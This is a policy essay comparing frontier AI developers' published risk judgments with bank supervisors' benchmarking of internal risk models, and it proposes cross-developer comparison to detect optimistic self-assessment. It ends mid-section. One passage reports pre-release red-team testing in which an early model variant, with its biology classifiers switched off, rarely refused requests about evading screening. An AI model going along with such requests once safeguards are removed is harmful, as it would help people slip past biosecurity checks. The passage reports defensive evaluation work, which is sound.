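# Comparing AI developers' risk judgments to detect optimistic self-assessment

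## What AI developers conclude about risk, and why published conclusions cannot be compared

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models that are among the most capable available. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, a company's staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into protected computer systems or cause other severe harm, and they write down their conclusion, or risk judgment. This judgment usually appears in a system card, a long document that the company publishes alongside the model, and sometimes in a separate risk report that covers several models.

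Each developer also sets its own rules for reaching the conclusion, in a safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks, and outside testers often contribute evidence, but the developer, which also sells the model, writes the thresholds, picks most of the tests and interprets the results.

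Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar arrangement for decades. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Supervisors check the estimates partly by asking many banks to rate the same portfolio. Whether a check like this could work for AI depends first on what a developer's risk judgment consists of.

### From test result to verdict

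A developer judges risk in three steps: it measures what the model can do, decides whether that ability crosses a threshold, and judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The developer can make a lenient choice at any step, and the final judgment may not show it.

A model's measured ability depends on the choice of test and on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out the model's full ability. A model with poor tools, few attempts or a clumsy prompt will score below what a determined user could get from it. The answer format matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the example of OpenAI's report on o3, a model released in April 2025. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory protocols written by the biosecurity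 organisation SecureBio. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have missed a real gain in virology, probably because the easier format had reached its ceiling. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format for that reason, since SecureBio published the recommended one only after the o3 report came out.

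Developers have no formula for deciding whether a test result means a model has reached a risk threshold, because the result is a number and the threshold describes what people could do in the world. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes some of the evidence. Participants worked with the model on two research exercises. In one, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared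 with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. However, no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside the developer knows what higher number would have triggered it, such as whether 30 days would have been enough when 15 was not. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can conclude in good faith that each new result is slightly too low, because each model is only modestly better than the last.

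To estimate residual risk, a developer must also decide how much to trust its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model under several configurations. Some variants had the full production safeguards, one had its biological classifiers (separate filters that screen inputs and outputs) switched off, and another had no biological safeguards. With full safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every time. A developer that tested only the complete product would not have noticed that its estimate of residual risk depended on the classifiers alone.

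Developers also change safeguards after assessing risk. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, but an estimate of residual risk from before August describes a product with different protections from the one people used afterwards.

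### Two developers' verdicts side by side

The table gives recent biology and cyber judgments from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Opus 5.5 judgments come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the Mythos 5.2 judgments come from the passages Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces its verdicts. The wording of OpenAI's biology threshold dates back to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

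| Developer and risk | Model version tested | Tests and elicitation | Safeguards assumed | Threshold wording | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (Mowshowitz) | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Participants used the model on research exercises; graders scored the results | Looser than on Fable 5.2, which is the same model | CB-2: novel weapons | Not reached |
| Anthropic, biology (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | A portfolio of tests, read against Mythos 5.1 | The same expanded safeguards as on Fable 5 and 5.1 | CB-1: non-novel weapons; CB-2: novel weapons | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
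| Anthropic, cyber (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Internal test suite, read against Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Same policy as Opus 5, with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks | No level in the card's summary | No indication of novel offensive capabilities |
| OpenAI, biology (Mowshowitz) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Separate tests for the High and Critical levels | Covered separately from the capability level | High: meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm | High |
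| OpenAI, cyber (Mowshowitz) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Tests chosen to inform the Critical level | Covered separately from the capability level | Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human help, or novel end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal | Critical |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower and an upper threshold for biology, and each places its newest models below the upper one. These conclusions are not directly comparable because the upper thresholds cover different capabilities. Anthropic's, called CB-2, concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's framework, in its April 2025 text, had two routes to its upper threshold, Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or it completes the whole production of a regulated or novel biological agent without human intervention. Suppose a model could produce a known, regulated agent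 by itself but could not invent new ones. Under that text, OpenAI would have to classify the model as Critical, while Anthropic could truthfully report that it had not reached CB-2.

The cyber rows show the reverse problem, since their verdicts look opposed but may be compatible. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and only the second mentions novel strategies. A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in hardened systems by itself meets the first. Anthropic might or might not consider such a model to have "novel offensive capabilities", because the summary of its card doesn't define "novel". The two entries could therefore describe models that differ in ability or, in principle, models of equal ability. Because each company judged its own model, readers can't tell from the published verdicts whether the difference comes from the models or from how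 the companies judged them.

Published verdicts also depend on how sure a developer has to be before reaching them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the product as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could give a novice meaningful help. It gave GPT-6.2 the same rating because it had determined that the models meet the High threshold. The same shift happened in cyber, where OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next frontier model and later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level. A company that chooses the higher rating when in doubt will have more dangerous-looking verdicts than one that waits for proof, even though it may well be more careful.

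Anthropic's recent negative verdicts also depend on each other. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5. It then judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and noted that the new model had not overcome several of the weaknesses that had kept the older one out of CB-2. Relying on earlier verdicts is a reasonable way to save effort, but it carries any mistake about the first model forward to the next. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's framework. A "not CB-2" verdict from before the change may therefore not mean the same thing as one from after it, even though Anthropic issued both.

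A model's name also doesn't show which version was tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on the day of the model's release in November. It had made them by 23 September, on a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Those observations concern the model's ability to do AI research, not biology or cyber, but in any of these areas, evidence about an early snapshot can be published under the finished model's name. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. One measurement of capability therefore has to support two estimates of residual risk, one for each group of users.

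The other large developers have used different units. Google's 2025 framework had "critical capability levels" with alert thresholds set below them, so a Google model could trigger an alert without reaching a critical level. Meta's framework of the same year defined its top tier partly by whether the company could mitigate the risk, which combines the second and third steps of the judgment. xAI's 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, which is a measure of refusals. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass xAI's test if it reliably refused restricted questions, but OpenAI could rate the same model High because it rates capability before it considers safeguards.

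### What the test reports leave out

Some of these differences would matter less if the cards gave enough detail for an outsider to redo the reasoning. Reed and colleagues checked whether they do, using STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM's developers took advice from people in government, universities, civil society and the AI companies. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

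Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, but only eight were met in full by any report. No report met the other seven, even in part. None gave a sample question from a test, a complete account of the elicitation, or a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Mowshowitz was still complaining about this last omission in November 2026. Individual tests met fewer criteria, because good practice in the account of one test was often missing from the account of another. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23.

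The omissions affect what a reader concludes. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better on each test, as expected. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of that test. The Opus 4 report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not make clear whether they required recalling facts or planning. A high score would be far more worrying if they required planning.

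Reed and colleagues also chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, and other companies had published too little for a useful comparison. But all three came out before the checklist existed, and the study left out trials with human participants and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Practice has changed since then. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, for example, has separate sections for the tests that bear on High and on Critical biological capability, which at least connects the evidence to the verdict. Better reporting would let outsiders see more of a developer's choices, but two developers could still choose differently.

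### Why a good policy is not a good judgment

The most systematic comparison of developers so far concerns their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

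Several findings help explain why the verdicts are hard to compare. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Phrases like "as appropriate" leave important decisions open, including whether to pause development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they treat a model as less of a problem when a rival has already released something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, which in a bank would be the first department to question an overly favorable estimate.

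Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written commitments, which they acknowledge may not match practice. The scores are therefore not evidence that Anthropic, at 34%, is right about CB-2 or that Cohere, at 8%, has underestimated anything. A developer with an excellent framework can run a weak test and interpret the results generously, and a cautious team can reach the right answer despite a thin framework. To check a judgment, someone has to examine the model and the evidence and decide whether the conclusion follows. A policy document is of little use for this, except to show which question the developer meant to answer.

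### The bank's version of the problem

Banks express their judgments of risk as numbers. A bank with permission to use an internal model, its own statistical model of credit risk, estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. It also estimates the loss given default, the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted, although some banks are allowed to estimate only the PD and take the loss figure from the rules. A formula from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, turns these numbers into a risk weight. Multiplying the loan by its risk weight gives its risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the basic minimum capital is 8% of the bank's total RWA. For example, a bank might lend a company €100 million, with a loss given default of 45% and two and a half years to run. At a PD of 1%,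 the formula for corporate loans gives a risk weight of about 92%, so the RWA are €92 million and the required capital is €7.4 million. At a PD of 0.5%, the risk weight is about 70% and the required capital is €5.6 million. Halving the PD estimate for the same loan therefore frees €1.8 million that the bank can lend elsewhere or pay out to its shareholders.

A bank has a motive for optimism because capital is expensive and each small cut in a PD reduces how much it needs. A frontier developer's motive is different. If it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it must build and run stronger safeguards, which block honest customers as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic loosened the Fable 5 blocks for this reason, and in the Opus 5.5 card it accepts a wider safety margin only while it works to reduce false positives. A high risk rating can also delay a release or restrict who may buy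 the model. Developers benefit from a lower rating mainly near the threshold, where a small difference changes what they have to do. They don't always act on this motive. OpenAI rated its own flagship at the highest cyber level and still released it, with extra safeguards, which suggests that how much a developer loses by being candid depends heavily on what its framework then requires.

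## The case for comparison: how bank supervisors test many banks on the same portfolio

Bank supervisors have the same problem with capital figures that readers have with AI developers' risk judgments. A bank that reports low risk-weighted assets may hold safe loans or may use an internal model that underestimates risk, and its published accounts fit either explanation. Supervisors therefore ask several banks to estimate the risk of the same portfolio. Because the loans are identical, any differences between the estimates must come from the banks' data, methods or judgment.

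A supervisor can compare banks using only their own estimates, without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows the true probability that a large, healthy company will default next year, and rebuilding every bank's model from scratch would take a huge number of modellers. The supervisor can then see which banks to question and ask them about specific differences, such as why their figure is half their competitors' for the same loan. A bank may have a good reason. But if the cause is self-serving optimism, meaning that the estimate is too low because a low estimate benefits the bank, the bank has to defend it to people who have seen how everyone else does the calculation.

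### The Basel exercise of 2013

An early example appears in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It covered trading books, which are the shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and derivatives that banks hold to trade. The Committee ran a first round in 2012 with 26 mostly simple portfolios. Seventeen internationally active banks from nine countries volunteered for the second round, including four American and eleven European banks.

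Each bank received descriptions of the same 42 imaginary portfolios. Thirty-five covered the usual kinds of trading, and seven were correlation trading portfolios, which are hedged positions in bundles of corporate debt. Most banks were still winding down correlation trading positions from before the 2008 crisis, and only ten of the 17 banks attempted those seven portfolios.

From 3 to 14 June 2013 the banks ran the portfolios through their models. The main output was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The banks calculated VaR every business day and three other measures once a week, including stressed VaR, which repeats the calculation with data from a period of market turmoil. In July they sent in their results and their answers to a questionnaire about how their models worked.

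The Committee's analysts then cleaned the data, dropping figures from models that no supervisor had approved and looking for banks that had misread a portfolio. They could usually spot a misreading from the starting price, because a bank that valued a position very differently from the others before any risk calculation had probably entered the wrong position. The analysts asked banks about doubtful figures and removed any that the bank could neither confirm nor correct. In September, teams of supervisors visited six of the banks to ask more detailed questions about their models.

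### Measuring the spread

After collecting the banks' answers, the supervisor has to measure their dispersion, which is how widely different firms' estimates of the same thing vary. Suppose five banks estimate one company's probability of default (PD) at 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.5%. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. With five answers, it runs from the second lowest to the second highest, so here it runs from 0.9% to 1.1% and is 0.2 percentage points wide. The coefficient of variation uses all five answers. It is the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, divided by the mean. Here the standard deviation is 0.36 percentage points and the mean is 1.0%, so the coefficient of variation is 36%.

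A gap of 0.2 points is small for risky borrowers and large for safe ones. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works with national bank supervisors, therefore uses a relative version. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) gives the formula for this interquartile dispersion, in which Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper ends of the middle half:

interquartile dispersion = |(Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)|

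For the five banks, that is 0.2 divided by 2.0, or 10%. The table shows what happens to each measure when the answers change.

| Case | Five PD estimates | Interquartile range | Interquartile dispersion | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.5% | 0.2 points | 10% | 36% |
| The lowest bank cuts its estimate | 0.1%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.5% | 0.2 points | 10% | 56% |
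| Every bank halves its estimate | 0.25%, 0.45%, 0.5%, 0.55%, 0.75% | 0.1 points | 10% | 36% |

If the lowest bank cuts its estimate to a fifth, the interquartile dispersion stays the same, because that bank was already outside the middle half. The measure therefore describes how far ordinary banks disagree but can't detect an extreme one. The coefficient of variation does change, and the EBA reports both. If all five banks halve their estimates, neither measure changes, because both are relative, even though every bank would then hold less capital.

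To find individual outliers, EBA first calculates a standard deviation that excludes answers below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. It then flags any answer at least two of these standard deviations from the median. For the five banks at the starting point, the calculation excludes 0.5% and 1.5%. The remaining three answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the normal band runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the rule flags both the lowest bank and the highest. With only five firms, the width of the band depends on just three answers, whereas EBA has 20 to 40 answers for most of its market portfolios.

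### What the Committee found

On the two most diversified portfolios, the coefficient of variation of the capital requirement was between 24% and 30%. For identical holdings of the simpler test positions, banks would have needed between €8.6 million and €18.5 million of capital. When the complex positions were added, the range was €6.3 million to €19.7 million, more than a threefold difference. Banks disagreed even more on some single positions, but part of that disagreement cancelled out when the Committee combined them.

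National supervisors might have caused some of this spread, because they can multiply the output of a bank's model by more than the standard minimum of 3. Their multipliers added noticeably to the spread in the 2012 round, where setting every multiplier to 3 cut the coefficient of variation from 31% to 23%. In 2013 the same adjustment raised it slightly, from 24% to 26% on the simpler portfolio and from 26% to 30% on the other. The Basel Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation came from the freedom its own rules gave banks in building their models.

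The Committee also measured how much some of those choices mattered. It had collected enough data to recalculate each bank's VaR using the same length of market history, the same approach to scaling (whether to turn a one-day loss into a ten-day one) and the same method of reading off the worst 1% of outcomes. This reduced the spread in VaR by about a third. The rest came from the histories of gains and losses that each bank had calculated for the portfolios. The banks therefore disagreed mostly about how the same holdings would have performed in the past, which depends more on data and pricing than on attitudes to risk.

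In the correlation trading portfolios, two banks reported significantly lower VaR than the others. Their models left out base correlation, which reflects how strongly the market expects companies in a bundle to default together. This may not have broken any rule, since the Basel framework doesn't require banks to model base correlation where it is immaterial to their own holdings. A supervisor who reviewed either model alone might have accepted the omission for that reason. Comparison with the other banks' figures showed how much the omission lowered the estimate on a portfolio where base correlation did matter.

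The correlation trading results also illustrate why a minimum standard does little to restrain an optimistic firm if the firm supplies the inputs. The rules used a standard formula to set a floor on the capital charge a bank's model could produce. The formula's output varied more between banks than any of the modelled measures, because each bank used its own estimates of PD and loss given default.

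The Committee did not judge which banks' modelling choices were correct or set an acceptable level of variation. It considered some diversity desirable, on the grounds that the financial system could be less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. The findings were still useful because they supported proposals the Committee had published that October, which would standardise several of the choices banks had been making differently and end the use of internal models for correlation trading.

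### The European exercise, from data to duty

Banks volunteered for the Basel exercise, but EU law requires banks to take part in similar exercises if they use internal models for credit or market risk. As adopted in 2013, Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, on supervisory benchmarking, requires these banks to report their results on set portfolios at least once a year and explain their methods. In a benchmarking exercise, a supervisor compares several firms' risk estimates for the same or similar exposures.

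The 2025 market exercise covered 43 banks from 13 countries. The EBA defined 105 instruments, such as options, bonds and currency forwards, and combined them into portfolios that were identical for every bank. The banks entered the positions on 30 January and did not change them afterwards. They first reported only each instrument's value at 5.30 p.m. on 6 February. If a bank's price fell outside the middle half of the reported prices, its national supervisor had to investigate and could ask the bank to price the instrument again. The banks calculated risk only after this check, over two weeks in June.

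Checking prices first keeps supervisors from mistaking confusion over instructions for real disagreement among banks. In the 2024 exercise, the banks' prices for currency instruments had an average interquartile dispersion of 19%, mostly because the instruction for entering currency forwards was unclear. After the EBA clarified it, the figure fell to 3% in 2025.

The average interquartile dispersion for VaR was 18% in 2020, 27% in 2021 and 14% in the 2025 exercise. EBA attributes the 2021 rise to volatile markets, not worse models. Dispersion in 2025 was much higher for the more complicated measures, at 27% for stressed VaR and 43% for a charge that covers defaults and downgrades. Results differ somewhat even where regulators prescribe the method. EBA (2026) put the 2025 average at 8% for the main component of the standardised approach, under which banks apply a common formula instead of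 their own models. A supervisor should therefore expect some spread from errors and differences of interpretation alone.

EBA sends each national supervisor a list of outliers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017) requires supervisors to treat extreme values as a sign of significant differences between banks, though according to its preamble an extreme value does not necessarily mean the bank's model is wrong. For credit risk, supervisors must also consider evidence that doesn't depend on other banks' answers, such as how a bank's estimates compare with the defaults and losses it later recorded. If a bank's documents aren't enough to reach a conclusion, the supervisor must collect more information, for example through interviews or a visit. Supervisors share their conclusions with EBA and the other supervisors concerned within three months of receiving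 EBA's report.

Article 78 also requires a supervisor to investigate when a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, or when banks' approaches have so little in common that their results vary widely. The supervisor must take corrective action if it can clearly identify that a bank's approach underestimates the capital requirement and that differences in the underlying risk don't explain this. It has no matching duty to correct an overestimate. The correction must not impose a preferred method or cause herd behaviour, so a supervisor cannot just order an outlier to copy the median bank.

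Few investigations of market models end in an adverse finding. Supervisors returned 39 assessments for the 2025 exercise, and 25 reported no deviation from the benchmarks. In 12 of the other 14, the supervisor accepted the explanation for the deviation. That left one unjustified underestimate and one unjustified overestimate, and supervisors gave both cases low priority. These numbers could mean that the models are now mostly sound, or that supervisors accept technical explanations too easily. The most common explanation was a difference in methodology, which a bank with an optimistic method would also give.

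### Imaginary instruments and real borrowers

Imaginary portfolios make banks' results easier to compare, but they may not resemble what a bank actually owns. In the 2013 exercise, the floor on the correlation trading charge took effect in only four of 68 test cases, yet four of the ten banks said it was binding on their real holdings. The Committee therefore warned against inferring actual capital levels from the test results. The EBA gives the same warning about its market exercise, and some supervisors explained deviations by noting that the test portfolios did not represent the bank's business.

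For credit risk, EBA uses loans that banks have actually made. Large companies, banks and governments rarely default, but they often borrow from several banks, so supervisors can compare different banks' PDs for the same named borrower. EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3117* (2026) proposes an updated list of such borrowers for use from 2027. A bank would report its estimates for every listed borrower to which it has lent, and for its other large exposures. This gives supervisors much of the comparability of an imaginary portfolio while using real lending decisions.

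Even then, two banks may have lent to the company on different terms or against different collateral. The European Commission requires supervisors to check whether this explains a difference between the banks' estimates, or whether the banks rank borrowers differently or attach different PDs to the same rank. Supervisors must ask the same questions when one bank classifies a borrower as in default and others don't. Such a disagreement is the closest equivalent in bank supervision to two AI developers disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

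Mortgages and small business loans are harder to compare because each bank has its own customers, so banks' PDs may differ simply because their borrowers do. To see how much this explains, EBA (2026), the report on the 2025 credit exercise, grouped banks by the share of their borrowers that had defaulted over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher PDs on average, but the groups overlapped heavily, and EBA concluded that the underlying risk did not seem to justify all of the spread. Similarly, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), which studied 35 large banks, found that estimated PDs matched actual default rates reasonably well across the whole group but much less well at individual banks, partly because of local circumstances.

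### More low estimates than high ones

The most suggestive result in the 2026 credit report is that unjustified estimates tended to be too low. Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios, they found around 10–13% of estimates too low without justification, while the share that was too high without justification rarely exceeded 5%. The EBA concluded that the remaining unwarranted variability came mainly from banks underestimating risk.

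If banks differed only through honest choices of method, unjustified estimates might fall about equally on both sides. Self-serving optimism would produce an excess of low ones. But the law requires supervisors to correct underestimates and not overestimates, so they have reason to examine low figures more closely and accept high ones more readily. The market exercise also found no such imbalance, although one case on each side is too few to prove anything. The excess of low estimates is a reason to investigate further, with better evidence from individual loans, but does not by itself show that banks skew their estimates in their own favor.

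There is somewhat firmer evidence that banks' estimates have moved closer together. Between 2015 and 2025, the range of PDs narrowed for lending to companies, lending to banks and property-secured retail loans. In corporate lending, the interval containing nearly all banks shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. The interquartile range hardly changed, so the convergence came from banks at the extremes. One would hope to see this pattern if supervisors were questioning outliers. But over the same period the EBA tightened the rules on how banks estimate PDs, and the European Central Bank carried out a large review of internal models, so we cannot attribute the narrowing to benchmarking alone. Estimates of loss given default showed no clear trend.

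The same report also gives some reason to doubt how much benchmarking adds. EBA used questionnaires covering 87 institutions to ask supervisors how they had used the credit results. In the largest group of responses, 49%, supervisors said they had not used the results to identify new potential underestimation. EBA explains that in many cases supervisors already knew about the problem and were dealing with it. That is plausible, given how many other inspections European banks undergo, but it means that comparison often confirmed what supervisors had learned by other means. In 2015 EBA had already described benchmarking as a useful tool, though not the only one, for deciding whether differences between banks are justifiable.

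Banks also complain about the cost. Responding to the April 2026 proposals, Bankenverband (2026), a German banking association, called the existing calculations very time-consuming and costly, and said that 15 years of historical loss data might be unattainable. The EBA wants to reduce the number of portfolios and reporting templates. It also says that banks benefit by learning how their risk estimates compare with those of others.

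The 49% is less discouraging for AI than it looks. Bank supervisors can ignore a benchmarking result because they have already approved the model, read its documentation and often visited the bank. A supervisor with little inside knowledge of frontier developers would probably learn more from a first comparison than a bank supervisor learns from a repeated one.

### What an AI version would copy

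In an AI version, every developer would assess the same reference case under the same conditions. The case could be a model or a file of evidence about one. Both options have practical problems, but they serve the same purpose as an imaginary portfolio. If Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about the same model, differences between models could not be the reason.

The supervisor would next need an equivalent of EBA's price check, to make sure the developers had understood the task in the same way. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored quite differently on the virology test's two answer formats. If two developers used different formats, their conclusions might differ for a reason as trivial as the mistaken currency forwards. The supervisor would catch some of these mismatches by asking every developer to reproduce one simple, known score before starting.

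Developers would also have to answer in comparable units. They report verdicts against their own thresholds, not numbers as banks do. The EBA faces a milder version of this problem because each bank has its own internal rating scale, and its 2026 proposals would have banks map those scales to a common one. An AI supervisor could ask every developer for a verdict under its own safety framework and for the same estimate, such as how much the model raises a novice's chance of completing a specified dangerous task. The answers might show that two developers agree about the danger and disagree only about where the threshold lies.

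The recalculation may be the most valuable part of the 2013 exercise to copy. After collecting the developers' first answers, a supervisor could ask them to judge again using the same elicitation, safeguards and threshold wording. If their conclusions then came much closer together, most of the original disagreement would have come from differences in those choices, and a common rule could remove it. If one developer still found much less risk than the others from the same test results, the supervisor could ask it the narrower question of why it judged those results differently.

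Somebody would then have to ask that question and be able to act on the answer. In the EU, a bank must take part and explain its methods, and its supervisor must follow up. The limits on corrective action also matter, because if developers expected a penalty merely for being different, their safest course would be to guess what the others would say, and the comparison would lose its value.

The small number of AI developers is a weakness. A comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would have five participants, the same number as in the worked example, where the outlier rule flagged two firms. The Basel Committee considered even 17 banks too few for robust statistical conclusions about what caused their differences. With five developers, the statistics could do little more than help decide whom to question first, and most of the useful information would come from the written explanations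 and the visits.

Some of the bank model already appears in proposals for AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the idea of capital buffers to frontier developers. To stop developers from gaming the measurements behind those buffers, it proposes standardised tables of risk factors, dual disclosure and third-party audit rights, all modelled on reforms introduced after banks gamed theirs. It acknowledges that the resulting estimates would be imperfect, as risk-weighted assets are, but argues that there is value in making developers produce and document them, link them to concrete controls and submit them to outside review. These measures constrain how each developer estimates the risk of its own models. Having several developers estimate the risk of the same model is a separate step. The comparisons by Stelling and colleagues and by Reed and colleagues did not take that step, since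 they scored safety frameworks and published test reports.

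## The case against reading much into disagreement between developers

A supervisor has good reasons to hesitate before suspecting a developer of optimism because it found far less danger in a model than four other developers did. Competent people often reach different conclusions from thin evidence, and developers who know that someone will compare their answers may stop reporting what they believe. Banks have made similar arguments about their own estimates for more than a decade, and bank supervisors have accepted some of them.

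### Honest reasons to disagree

AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the long record of loans that a bank uses to estimate default rates. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend on context, and there is little data on them. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about who would misuse a model and what would stop them, and two careful teams can make different assumptions.

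According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' thresholds for cyber risk, for example, often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Suppose a model can carry out most of an attack on a hospital network but gets stuck at one step that an experienced hacker could get past. A developer that assumes a novice attacker will judge the risk low, and one that assumes an expert will judge it high, even though they agree about what the model can do.

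Developers also choose the baseline for judging a model's risk, and most frameworks measure that risk relative to existing AI models. GovAI points out that relative risk at least allows meaningful comparisons when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that measuring risk this way can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A developer could adopt this baseline in good faith and still judge risks too leniently.

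Developers that agree about a model's abilities may still judge its risk differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how often developers test and in how large a buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold. A developer that tests rarely needs a larger buffer, because the model may improve a lot before the next test. It might therefore reasonably declare a threshold crossed when a developer that tests every month, with the same test result, would not.

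Developers' risk judgments can also differ because their safeguards and customers differ. The EBA explains in a footnote to its *Technical advice on benchmarking pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* (2015) that two banks with identical loans can have different losses if one phones late payers within a week and the other waits 120 days. Their capital figures should then differ too. Similarly, a developer that watches for misuse and closes accounts quickly may face less residual risk than one that lets anyone download the same model.

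A supervisor could remove many of these differences by asking every developer about the same reference case, with the attacker, baseline and safeguards specified. But it could not specify how to interpret weak evidence. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2, for example, the model seemed to save participants a lot of time, but their submissions scored poorly for feasibility. Even without a commercial motive, one team might give more weight to the time saved and another to the poor feasibility. To separate optimism from a difference in method, a supervisor would need to see how the same developers judge many cases rather than just one.

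The youth of the science is a weaker excuse for disagreement than it sounds, because a science can stay young for a long time. When the Basel Committee first compared banks' models for the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and downgrades in the trading book, the results varied widely, and the Committee suggested that this was partly because the models were new. A year later the spread had narrowed, perhaps because practice had matured, or because the second round included only models that supervisors had approved. Yet in the European exercise of 2025, a charge of this kind still had about three times the dispersion of value at risk. The two exercises used different banks and measures, so they don't show a single trend, but time alone clearly did not make the banks' results agree.

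### What variety is worth

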